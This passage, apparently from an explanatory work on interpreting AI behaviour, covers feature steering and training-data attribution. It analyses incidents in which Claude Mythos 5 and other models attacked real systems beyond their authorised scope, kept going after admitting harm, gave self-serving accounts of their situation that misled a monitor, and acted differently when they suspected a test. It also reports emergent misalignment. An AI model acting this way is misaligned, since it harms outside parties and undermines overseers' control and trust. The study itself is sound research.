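where own_r does not depend on the signal and γ_r is a fixed slope. If γ_r is negative, the part is a counterweight, and its contribution rises as the signal weakens. One unit in Gemma-2-9B went from −2.1 to +3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the signal.

A part that switched on only after a failure would do nothing until the signal fell below some level. The measurements fitted a straight line much better than that pattern. Lines the researchers fitted to measurements at three signal strengths typically predicted the measurements at two others to within 9% of a part's range. Of the 81 later parts they examined, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights.

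The two accounts can give the same figure for self-repair. Suppose A contributes 7, a counterweight contributes −3 and the rest contributes 1, for a score of 5. Without A, the counterweight's contribution goes to 0 and the score falls to 1. Self-repair is −4 − (−7) = 3, as it was with the backup. But in the intact network, removing the counterweight would raise the score by 3, while removing an inactive backup would do nothing. The accounts also differ on small changes to A, since a counterweight starts to compensate as soon as A weakens.

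The evidence for counterweights is good for the true-or-false task, but the researchers had selected parts that visibly promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. The straight-line relationship also holds only within the signal's normal range. In GPT-2's name circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test were counterweights, so some of the others may still be ordinary backups.

### What steering a feature shows

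Steering means artificially raising or lowering a feature's activation while the model runs. If raising F makes a model refuse questions, F can produce refusals, but it may not have produced the refusal someone wants to explain. The pigeon that pecks at red cards might also peck if someone stimulated its brain with electricity, but that isn't why it pecked at the card. Steering also often pushes a feature far above its normal range, where it may affect parts of the network that it does not usually influence.

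*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) shows how large the difference can be. Che and Li re-examined two features in a small Gemma model that earlier researchers had linked to familiar and unfamiliar names. These features are much like the ones behind Claude's invented answers. When Che and Li steered the feature for unfamiliar names as strongly as the original study had, the model declined to answer 79% of questions, up from 33%.

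They then set the same feature, at the name only, to a value near the top of its normal range. The share rose by 1.5 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no change. Setting the feature beyond its normal range, again at the name only, raised the share by 12 points.

A second experiment used things with two names, such as the game Battlefield Play4Free, also known as BFP4F. The model's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when questions used the common name, which also activated the familiarity feature more strongly. Copying all the activations at the feature's location from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt recovered 10.6 points of this gain, but copying only the familiarity feature lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. The familiarity feature alone therefore does not explain why the common name helped.

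To measure this more generally, Che and Li take pairs of prompts, one that tends to produce the behaviour and one that does not. Installation copies the feature's value from the first prompt into the second, and removal copies it the other way. Each result is a share of the normal difference between the prompts:

installation = rise in the behaviour after copying the value in ÷ normal difference, and

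removal = fall in the behaviour after copying the value out ÷ normal difference.

A third test, called rescue, disturbs an earlier part of the network, restores the feature, and measures how much of the lost behaviour returns. For comparison, the table includes three wider patterns of activity: a set of 147 features for matching verbs to singular or plural subjects, and two average differences in activations between familiar and unfamiliar names.

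| What they tested | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set of verb features, Pythia | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Average difference for names, Llama | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Average difference for names, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Single feature for unfamiliar names, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 | not tested |
| Single feature for familiar names, Gemma | 0.05 | 0.20 | not tested |

The model normally declined questions about unfamiliar names 27.7 points more often than questions about familiar ones. Installing the unfamiliar-name feature accounted for 12% of that gap, or about 3 points, and none of the results for the two single features was clearly different from zero. The tests can give high values when a set of features carries the behaviour, as they did for the verb features.

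Installing the pattern in Llama nearly reproduces the behaviour, but removing it has little effect, which shows why one test is not enough. Che and Li suggest that other parts of the model may be compensating, as A's backup did in the worked example. A low removal score is therefore weak evidence that a model does not use a feature.

These results do not refute the account of Karpathy's invented paper, which concerns a different model and groups of features rather than single ones. But they show which of its experiments are stronger evidence. Making the model invent a sport for Michael Batkin shows only what the familiarity features can do. In the Karpathy prompt, the features were already active and suppressing them changed the answer, which is much closer to showing that they caused the original answer. The missing experiment is to lower the features only as far as the values they have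 for a name like Josh Batson's.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, reached a similar conclusion for steering that adds the average difference in activations between two tasks. In the two settings they tested, this steering changed the answer, but not by recreating the activations the model normally has when it performs the task. Copying the normal activations at one layer gave less than 2% of the gain from copying them at all the remaining layers.

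### Describing a feature by its triggers and its effects

A feature's label can hide the same gaps. "The war feature was active" may mean that the feature responds to text about war, or that it makes the model write about war. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that responds mainly to text about business and competition but promotes words about war. Together, these facts suggest that it helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A researcher who knew only what activates the feature would call it a business feature, and would not expect amplifying it to promote words about war.

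Most automatic descriptions of a feature are based on the texts that activate it most. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these with descriptions based on the feature's effects, which they found either by reading off which words the feature's weights favour or by amplifying the feature and recording which words became more likely. They tested every description for both triggers and effects. To test triggers, they had a language model write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the first five activated it more on average. To test effects, they gave a judge three sets of text, one from a model with this feature amplified and two with random features amplified, and the judge had to pick the set that matched the description.

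Descriptions based on triggers usually did better on the trigger test, and descriptions based on effects did better on the effect test. The largest gaps were 15 to 30 percentage points, but others were much smaller. For one set of features in Gemma-2, the judge picked the right text 49% of the time with trigger descriptions and 57% with the words favoured by the weights, compared with 33% for guessing. Combining the sources worked best overall.

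Like other steering experiments, the effect test shows what a feature can do when amplified, which may not be what it does at normal strength. A single description of a feature's effects may also not fit every prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out that a feature can be reliably active whenever a model copies something, while ablating it changes different words depending on the prompt.

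Several evaluations now score triggers and effects separately, including those in *Circuit Insights* (2025) and *SAEExplainer* (2026). *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a third score for the link between them. In its example, a feature responds to words about cats and promotes words such as "cute" and "lovely". The system proposes one description of the triggers, one of the effects and one of the connection, tests each, and revises any that fail. In 70.7% of the features whose triggers and effects could both be described reliably, the two had different meanings, so a single label would mislead people about most of these features.

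The score for the link is the weakest of the three. A language model reads the evidence and rates from 1 to 5 how well the proposed connection makes sense of both ends. Its ratings agreed closely with those of two researchers, but the model and the researchers were all rating coherence. A network could link two unrelated topics because of an accident in its training data, and a correct description of that link might get a low rating. Showing that the link is real would require tracing the feature's effect through the parts of the network between it and the output.

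Standard benchmarks do not score the three gaps separately. MIB gives a circuit one score for how well it reproduces a behaviour as a whole, so a circuit that is wrong only in an early step can score the same as one that is wrong only in a late step. Its interchange interventions test a single intermediate variable, such as the carry in addition, but not what set the variable or whether a backup could replace it. Che and Li's tests measure whether a model depends on a feature, and Liu and colleagues' scores cover a feature's triggers and effects, but no one has yet combined them into a benchmark that scores an explanation of one output on all three gaps.

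## Did Claude Mythos 5 attack real systems because it believed they were simulated?

Tracing features works for a single short answer, but is much harder for a run in which a model takes almost 2,000 actions over many hours. When such a run goes wrong, the explanation is often a single sentence about what the model believed. In July 2026, Anthropic gave this kind of explanation for the behaviour of several of its models, including Claude Mythos 5. The company tested the explanation and withdrew it six weeks later.

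Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model had to find hidden data on a fictional company's network. The prompt said that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. In their chains of thought, some of the models kept calling the real internet a simulation. On 30 July, Anthropic therefore said that the models had attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the exercise. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) repeated this as fact, reporting that Mythos 5 had acted "believing it was part of a simulation".

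In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made strong claims about "what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed". Even if the July explanation had been true, it would have been a one-step explanation, because it left out how the model came to believe, against the evidence, that the systems were simulated, and whether it would have attacked them without that belief.

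### Rival explanations and how to test them

Anthropic now describes the behaviour as biased reasoning combined with recklessness, and also found signs of what it calls a momentum effect. Each explanation leads to a different prediction.

| Explanation | Why the model attacked | What to expect if this is right |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | It took the targets to be simulated | Evidence that they are real reduces attacks |
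| Biased reasoning | It read the evidence in whatever way let it continue | It judges the same evidence differently outside the task |
| Recklessness | It carried on although it might do harm | Evidence of reality changes its statements but not its actions |
| Momentum | It had already started | An interruption stops it, but the effect wears off |

More than one of these explanations can be true. For example, a model could reach a sincere belief through biased reasoning and then act on it recklessly.

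The main test was resampling. The researchers cut the transcript of the run at a chosen point, edited what came before, and had the model continue from there many times. Another language model then graded whether each continuation still included the harmful action. Because the rest of the transcript stays the same, any change in the results is due to the edit. When a continuation lasted several turns, a Claude model generated the outside systems' replies, so the reruns affected nobody.

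Anthropic says that neither the edits nor the invented replies perfectly reproduce the original conditions. The reruns also start from a transcript that may already contain harmful behaviour, which may make further harmful behaviour more likely. The researchers could not check every grade by hand, so they are more confident in differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

### The same evidence, in and out of the run

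The researchers showed each piece of evidence from the run on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be probably real. In its chain of thought during the run, the model had clearly judged only three pieces, about 1%, to be real. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the remaining 27%.

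The comparison is not quite even, since the copies had to answer a question that the model in the run could ignore. The model in the run also had a reason to be sceptical, because its prompt said that it had no internet access. Suppose this justified being 99% sure that everything was simulated, and that each new piece of evidence was twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. After one piece, the probability that the internet was real would still be only 2 ÷ (2 + 99), or about 2%. After seven independent pieces it would be

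2⁷ ÷ (2⁷ + 99) = 128 ÷ 227 ≈ 56%.

The prompt could therefore excuse the model for dismissing a few odd signs, but the run contained far more than seven, even if many were related. This is good evidence of biased reasoning. It does not show that the belief was insincere, because people can also form sincere beliefs by misreading evidence.

The timing of the model's denials is a bigger problem for the belief explanation. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to its plan, around action 70, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and later to almost zero. If the model had committed to its plan because it believed nothing was real, the denials should have been most common beforehand, but they mostly came afterwards.

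The original chain of thought fits this pattern. Soon after committing to the plan, the model wrote that going ahead would not be okay if the internet were real. It then wrote that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated.

The model's answers also depended on how the researchers questioned it, not just on the evidence. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question, but in 27% when the researchers framed the question as a private note that the operators would not read. When the model had admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

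In one exchange, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead, it called this a "lazy hedge" and lowered the figure to 1 to 2% or less. But even a sincere estimate of 5% would not have justified the attack. If harming a real company is 100 times as bad as finishing the exercise is good, the expected harm is 0.05 × 100 = 5 times the benefit, and the model should stop unless the chance is below 1%. A full explanation therefore needs both the model's belief that the target was probably simulated and its recklessness about the remaining chance of harm.

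Anthropic warns that the wording of such questions changed the answers, and that models don't always write down everything that influences them. So the researchers also looked at the model's activations. One tool, the natural language autoencoder, turns activations into a paragraph of text. In 44 of the 234 actions for which the model explicitly called its environment simulated, the paragraph indicated that the environment was real. With a second tool, the researchers found traces of words such as "perhaps" slightly more often than usual when the model called its environment simulated (11.6% of positions in the text, against 8.2%).

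This may mean the model had doubts it did not express, but Anthropic treats the evidence as weak. Natural language autoencoders can produce made-up details, and the second tool gives only a score for single words. Similar tools did not improve predictions of behaviour in Karvonen and colleagues' tests.

### What stopped the model and what did not

The most direct test of the belief explanation was to make the target look more real, which the researchers did at action 67, just before the model committed to its plan. The model wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of the unedited reruns and 88% of the reruns with added signs of reality. If the belief explanation were right, the model should have attacked less often with these signs added, but it went out of bounds in about 45% of reruns with or without them. Adding signs that the target was simulated made no clear difference either.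 At an earlier point, when the model was still exploring, it went out of bounds more often, but the edits again had no significant effect.

The edit may have been too weak to change what the model believed, even if it changed the model's remarks. In that case, the steady rate of attacks would not count against the belief explanation. In a related test that combined both points in the run, researchers asked the model at the end of the reruns whether its actions might affect real people or systems. It acknowledged this 17% of the time after signs of reality and 10% of the time without them, with large uncertainty.

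Another set of reruns used a much stronger edit, a line stating that the system was on the public internet and was not a replica. The model then never continued by its original route. The belief explanation is therefore partly right, because what the model took to be real did affect its actions, but only when there was almost no room for doubt. In 22% of these reruns, however, the model kept its plan and looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

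Reminding the model of the task's scope often stopped it, even though the reminder gave no new evidence about whether the systems were real. The researchers inserted a message near points where the model had taken harmful actions, saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model never stopped without this reminder. It stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing in the transcript, in 55% when one turn of the model's own activity followed it, in 45% with two turns and in 40% with three.

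Anthropic interprets this as momentum, meaning that the model kept attacking partly because it was already doing so. Models might also give more weight to recent text, whatever it says. Inserting three turns of unrelated activity between the reminder and the action would help distinguish these explanations. If the model then stopped 90% of the time, that would mean that continuing the attack had weakened the reminder's effect. Momentum also can't explain why the model first chose the plan.

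### The same explanation for three different models

In July, Anthropic had offered one explanation for all three incidents. The reruns suggest that it fits the models very differently.

| Model | Edit to the transcript | Share of reruns that carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | none | about 45% |
| | signs that the target is real | about 45% |
| | unambiguous statement that it is real | 0% by the original route |
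| Claude Opus 4.7 | none | 69% |
| | record showing that the target is a real business | 67% |
| | notice that access is not permitted | 23% |
| | message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |
| Internal research model | none | 94.5% |
| | real company's name replaced with an invented one | 100% |
| | model's reasoning starts by saying the target is real | 0% |

Opus 4.7 had written in its chain of thought that the website and its users were real. It took them to be part of the exercise because the company had almost the same name as the fictional target and the model could reach it from the test network. It wrongly believed that it had permission, so telling it that access was not permitted made a large difference. Showing it that the company was real made almost no difference, because it already believed that.

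The July explanation fits the internal research model best. This model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. Near the end of the run, it recognised a real company's name and stopped. "It stopped because it realised the company was real" is an incomplete explanation, because the model stopped in only 5.5% of reruns from the same point. The name probably mattered, since the model never stopped when given an invented one. It stopped every time only when the researchers started its reasoning with a statement that the target was real.

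This model was also biased against treating evidence as real. While it was deciding, it described 31% of the evidence as real, whereas separate copies that saw the same evidence out of context described 66% as real. But the researchers also tested the model with a command for ending the task without a penalty if the environment had failed. In every rerun that started when its target went offline, it used the command within four turns. So it attacked outsiders partly because it had no way to give up.

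### Is "biased reasoning" a cause?

Saying that the model ignored the evidence because its reasoning was biased may only repeat what needs explaining. If "biased" just means that the model read evidence in a way that favoured continuing, the word summarises the difference between 79% and 1% without explaining what caused it. "Recklessness" has the same problem, since a willingness to risk harm is close to a description of what the model did.

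These labels explain something only if changing what they refer to would change the behaviour. In the internal research model, replacing the biased conclusion with the correct one ended the attack, so the bias was part of the cause. The evidence is weaker for Mythos 5, because in the reruns from action 67 it often wrote that the target might be real but attacked just as often. It also denied that the target was real more often after it had committed to the plan. This suggests that the bias explains Mythos 5's writing better than its actions, and that the plan may have caused the biased reasoning rather than the reverse.

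Whatever caused the model's reasoning, it could mislead others. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. It flagged about 50% when the chain of thought was removed, so with the reasoning included it had in effect treated the attack as the result of a belief that the systems were simulated.

Comparing models also suggests that biased reasoning is not enough to explain the attacks. Anthropic ran each model 60 times in situations designed to bring out biased reasoning, and scored the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while most older models averaged between 4.5 and 6. But in a separate simulated exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 22% for Opus 4.7 and 21% for Opus 4.6. Older models may have been less able to carry out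 an attack, and the two evaluations used different situations. Still, if biased reasoning alone drove the attacks, the models that showed the most of it should not have been among the least harmful.

Anthropic says it trusts chains of thought and answers to questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them, and is less certain about reruns and readings of activations. This ranking is hard to defend for questions about causes, because relying on the chain of thought led to the mistake in July, and only the reruns could show what the model's actions depended on.

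### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic also searched Mythos 5's training for the cause of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. It focused on reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for its results. The share of training episodes with mild forms of biased reasoning fell from 3.4% early in training to 2.0% late in training, but it should have risen if the rewards had taught Mythos 5 to reason this way. The most common of these forms was arguing that breaking a rule didn't matter because the tests would not check for it.

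The excuse used in the incident, that harmful actions were acceptable in a simulation, appeared in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes. Most of these were computer tasks in which a flaw made the intended solution unavailable. The model was right that the websites in these tasks were simulated. Anthropic suggests that models may learn from such training to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. This is plausible, but the excuse became less common during training.

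A decision about the training tasks offered a clearer possible explanation. The company had built some impossible tasks that rewarded a model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and another without them. The versions also differed in other ways, such as a penalty for asking unnecessary questions. The company released the version without the tasks because employees found it more usable and its alignment scores were only slightly worse. It now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake.

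In a later experiment, the researchers started from a copy of the model saved midway through training, which averaged about 5.2 on the scale for biased reasoning. Training it further on a broader set of alignment tasks lowered the average to 2.8, while the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1. Because the researchers changed the training, this is stronger evidence than a trend. It explains why Mythos 5's reasoning was more biased than it could have been, but not why the bias arose, since adding tasks can reduce a bias that their absence did not cause.

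### A second incident, in a British test

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a separate incident in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* says that models acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) places those 17 in nine of the model's 43 runs. Internet access was deliberate in this exercise. In August, UK AISI wrote that it could not yet tell how far the model had believed it was in a fictional test, a more cautious position than Anthropic's statement a few days earlier.

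In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reported AISI's own reruns of the most serious attack in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During long tasks, a model periodically replaces its transcript with a summary and continues from that. In this run, the summary had called real people "personas", so a mistaken description could persist even after the evidence for it was gone. The researchers corrected such wording and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the targeted software developer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated replies or asked it directly about the situation. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

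With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still continued the attack in all 25 runs when given all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 runs.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's reruns, in which one unambiguous line was enough to stop the original plan. The position of the information may explain the difference. Anthropic put its line in the latest output the model had seen, while AISI's clarifications were spread through a long summary that still included the model's plan for its next steps. This would fit the finding that a reminder of scope worked much better when it came last.

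The gap between answers and actions also appeared in other models. Six of the seven models tested, including two from OpenAI, often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. When the models were asked only whether the developer was real, the gap was clear for just three Claude models, so the result partly depends on the wording of the question.

Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the other runs, the model may never have considered whether its target was real. If it didn't, the attack can be explained without assuming that the model believed the target was simulated or weighed the evidence in a biased way.

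Järviniemi and colleagues interpret Mythos 5's answers as "motivated reasoning", in which the conclusion a model needs for its task affects how it argues. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the developer was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file showing that the developer used an AI coding assistant, although many real developers use one. All the invalid arguments they found favoured the view that the developer was simulated. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 more often said that the developer was simulated. Another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen in the meantime and found that in 18 of 25 runs the new evidence suggested the developer was real.

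The one-sided errors are weaker evidence than they seem. The developer was real, so a model arguing otherwise had few valid arguments. A better test would reverse the incentive by giving the model a task it could complete only if the target were real. Errors favouring "real" would then mean that the model was arguing for whatever the task required, while errors still favouring "simulated" would more likely reflect a general habit of assuming simulations.

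### Better training or better recognition of tests?

AISI and Anthropic both built simulated exercises to see whether other models would behave the same way. AISI used 100 scenarios, gave each model two to five main runs of each, and counted how often the model attempted the final step of an attack. Anthropic counted any severely harmful action.

| Model | AISI: attempted the final step | Anthropic: any severely harmful action |
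|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | not included |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | not included |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | not included |

Mythos 5 was by far the worst in both exercises, and newer Claude models attacked less, but the newer models' rates differ greatly between the two exercises. Anthropic used a broader measure. It also had another model actively try to bring out bad behaviour, so it expects its figures to be too high.

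According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about why the newer models did better. Anthropic attributes the improvement to training, and its experiment with alignment tasks supports this. Järviniemi and colleagues argue that the newer models may instead have become better at recognising tests of their alignment. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in such a test in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test might not behave well elsewhere.

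Anthropic's experiment does not rule out the possibility that the extra training tasks taught the model to recognise simulated scenarios. The experiment measured biased reasoning in such scenarios, so learning to recognise them would also have improved the model's score.

A model may behave better if it suspects an alignment test but worse if it thinks its surroundings are simulated. GPT-6 Astra often attacked, but in 89% of its runs it stated that the replies it received were fabricated, so Järviniemi and colleagues do not know how it would behave on the real internet. In Anthropic's exercise, the newer Claude models took severely harmful actions only when they said, correctly, that the environment was fake. This does not establish that the belief caused the actions, because Mythos 5's reruns showed that a model can give this reason without its actions depending on it.

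The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) extends the question to later models. Anthropic's internal measurements showed signs that the model was treating the situation as a test, and acting on this, in 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this changes the newest model's behaviour, or in which direction. Researchers could suppress the model's features for being tested and see whether attacks return. If the attacks did not return, better training would be the more likely explanation for their absence.

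The evidence so far comes from Anthropic, which trained Mythos 5, and from AISI, whose own test went wrong. Both have arranged for METR to review their incidents independently, but neither investigation includes METR's conclusions. Anthropic agreed to give METR access to employees and to transcripts beyond the incidents, initially for eight weeks. This access could help answer questions that AISI had to leave open because it had no detailed information about how the models were trained.

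## Can an explanation of behaviour be traced back to training?

Anthropic had the records of Mythos 5's training but found no single root cause for the model's biased reasoning. Biologists can explain an animal's behaviour by describing how its body produces that behaviour, or how the species came to have such a body. Similarly, an explanation of a model's output can describe how the model produces it or how training shaped the model, and a search through training records can add to the second kind of explanation.

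### Why the warbler left on 25 August

In 1961, the biologist Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer home in New Hampshire started flying south on the night of 25 August. Cold air had arrived that day on a north wind, and the shortening days had already made the bird ready to migrate. Mayr called these proximate causes because they acted on that individual bird. He also gave two ultimate causes, which explain why warblers respond to cold air and short days at all. Warblers eat insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter, and they had evolved genes for migrating. A screech owl nesting nearby had no such genes and stayed.

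The proximate causes of an AI model's output are the prompt and the computation that follows, and the ultimate causes are in the model's training. For example, the fingers in the tench photograph are a proximate cause of the label, and the anglers' photographs in the training data are an ultimate cause.

Hitchcock and Woodward's account only partly supports the idea that the ultimate cause always gives the deeper explanation because it explains where the mechanism came from. None of the three explanations for the loan refusal lets us work out what the model would have done if the bank had trained it on other loans. An explanation that treats the training data as a variable could, but it might not let us work out what would happen if the applicant earned 5 thousand more. Neither kind of explanation answers all the what-if questions that the other does, so we can't rank the two.

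After training, the training history affects a model's outputs only through the weights. Two networks with the same weights give the same probabilities for the same prompt, however they were trained. The weights and the two applications therefore explain why the model refused this applicant rather than that one. The training history explains a different contrast, such as why the model counts debt twice rather than once. Similarly, the lack of insects in winter explains why warblers leave and owls stay, but not why this warbler left on the 25th rather than the 20th.

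A generalisation that covered both the training data and the input would be deeper than either explanation alone, for the same reason that Newton's formula is deeper than Galileo's. It would show how the mechanism, which the loan rule takes as given, varies with its causes. AI researchers have an advantage over Mayr in looking for such a generalisation, because a company can change the data and train a model again, while nobody can rerun the evolution of warblers.

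### Estimating the effect of one training example

Training-data attribution is the attempt to work out which training examples are responsible for an output. Its best-known tool, the influence function, estimates how the model would have differed if one example had been missing. Koh and Liang adapted it from statistics for neural networks in 2017. Researchers rely on estimates because retraining a large model for every question would cost far too much.

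Let θ be the model's weights after training on n examples, L(z, θ) its error on example z, and m(θ) whatever someone wants to explain, such as the probability of a particular answer. Removing z changes m by about

change in m ≈ (1/n) × ∇m(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

The last term, ∇L, measures how the error on z would change with each weight, and so how hard z pulled on the weights. H measures how strongly all the examples together resist such a pull, and multiplying by its inverse gives how far the weights move. The first gradient, ∇m, then converts that movement into a change in the output.

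Suppose a model has a single weight and learns to predict the average of ten numbers. The average is 5, and one of the numbers is 14. If the error is half the squared difference, ∇L for the 14 is 5 − 14 = −9, while H and ∇m are both 1. According to the formula, removing the 14 will change the model's prediction by −9 ÷ 10 = −0.9, to 4.1. Retraining on the other nine numbers gives (50 − 14) ÷ 9 = 4. The estimate is slightly off because the formula assumes a tiny change to the training data, and removing one example in ten is a larger change than that.

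Each example is a much smaller share of a large model's training data, but there are other problems. H has a row and a column for every weight, so researchers can only approximate it roughly. The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest possible error, but developers usually stop training large networks before then.

One way to check whether a training example influenced a model's behaviour is to remove it, retrain the model, and compare the results. In a large network, however, one example often matters less than chance differences between training runs, such as the order of the data. Researchers can instead remove many random groups of examples, retrain without each group, and see whether the predicted changes in behaviour correlate with the actual ones. For a large language model, this would mean repeating pre-training, its initial training on an enormous collection of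 text, many times. Pre-training is the most expensive part of development, so most checks use small models or fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialised set of examples.

The results for language models are mixed. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers filtered the data or gave some examples more weight. Chang and colleagues (2025) applied a refined method to a model with 8 billion weights and a pre-training collection of 160 billion pieces of text. On factual questions, their method was best at finding examples that affected the model's answers, but an ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact. Some of the influential passages merely made certain names or kinds of answer more likely.

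A training passage can influence an answer even if a reader would not recognise it as the source. *Under the Influence* (2026) argues that earlier evaluations on pre-training data did not check whether the highest-scoring examples have the property that matters for the behaviour. Suppose a model gives a rude reply in French, and the highest-scoring examples are all in French. They may have made the reply more likely because of their language, in which case a researcher looking for the source of the rudeness would be reading the wrong documents.

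Retraining without those documents wouldn't settle this, because it would remove the French along with any rudeness. A better experiment would be to make the documents polite, keep them in French and retrain. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* studies interventions of this kind in fine-tuning, comparing the effects of deleting influential examples, giving them more weight and rewriting their responses. In terms of why-questions, deletion contrasts an example with its absence, while rewriting contrasts it with a similar example that differs in one respect.

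*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that any single kind of attribution method may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever kind supports their claim about what influenced a model. This matters in practice when a publisher wants payment for the use of its articles and the developer does not want to pay.

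In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trace a generated text back to training data by adjusting the model to make that text more likely and then less likely, and measuring how the model's error on each training example changes. Their method did better than earlier methods on measures of influence, but they still describe finding the most influential training data as a fundamental open problem.

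### From bad car advice to bank robbery

Researchers can trace a behaviour to training more reliably when they choose the training themselves. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

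One control experiment changed only the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. A model trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned, although the code was just as insecure. Training on insecure code is therefore too crude an explanation of the misalignment, which depended on what giving such code to an unsuspecting user implied about the assistant.

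The training data doesn't have to involve programming either. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) wrote correct and incorrect advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set. Incorrect advice on any of the subjects produced broad misalignment, but correct advice did not. When a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than obviously wrong advice.

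Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary one, so the effect does not depend on fine-tuning undoing safety training. They also produced broad misalignment through reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than thousands of written answers, so they suggest that misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents something like it.

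To find that representation, they compared the model's features before and after fine-tuning, a method called model diffing. They ran both versions on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers and ranked 2.1 million sparse autoencoder features by how much their average activation had risen. They steered each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. Raising the most effective one, which they named "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and lowering it in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

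In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated this with four open-weight models. After fine-tuning on harmful advice about medicine, law or security, the models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. Copies trained on good advice about the same subjects did so less than 0.5% of the time. The researchers then picked around 30 features per model with suspicious descriptions, such as sarcasm or manipulation, and steered them. Steering could cause misalignment for about a fifth of these features, but almost never for randomly chosen features that had also become more active. This comparison is a useful control because steering almost any feature hard enough changes a model's output.

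They found that how much fine-tuning had raised a feature did not predict how much misalignment it caused when steered, so a list of the largest changes inside a model does not by itself explain its new behaviour. They also found that the features that were best at causing misalignment were not always good at removing it. Steering one feature in Gemma 3 produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% from fine-tuning itself. As with Claude's familiarity features, the evidence from lowering a feature is stronger than the evidence from raising one. In Gemma 2, lowering a feature for megalomaniacal declarations reduced misalignment to about 1%.

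### Was the persona there before?

If fine-tuning strengthens a persona that already exists, the persona must come from earlier training. Wang and colleagues interpreted features by finding which texts in public collections of web pages and chats activated them most. The toxic persona feature responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. The model may have learned the persona from such texts, but the texts that activate a feature most strongly are not necessarily the ones that created it.

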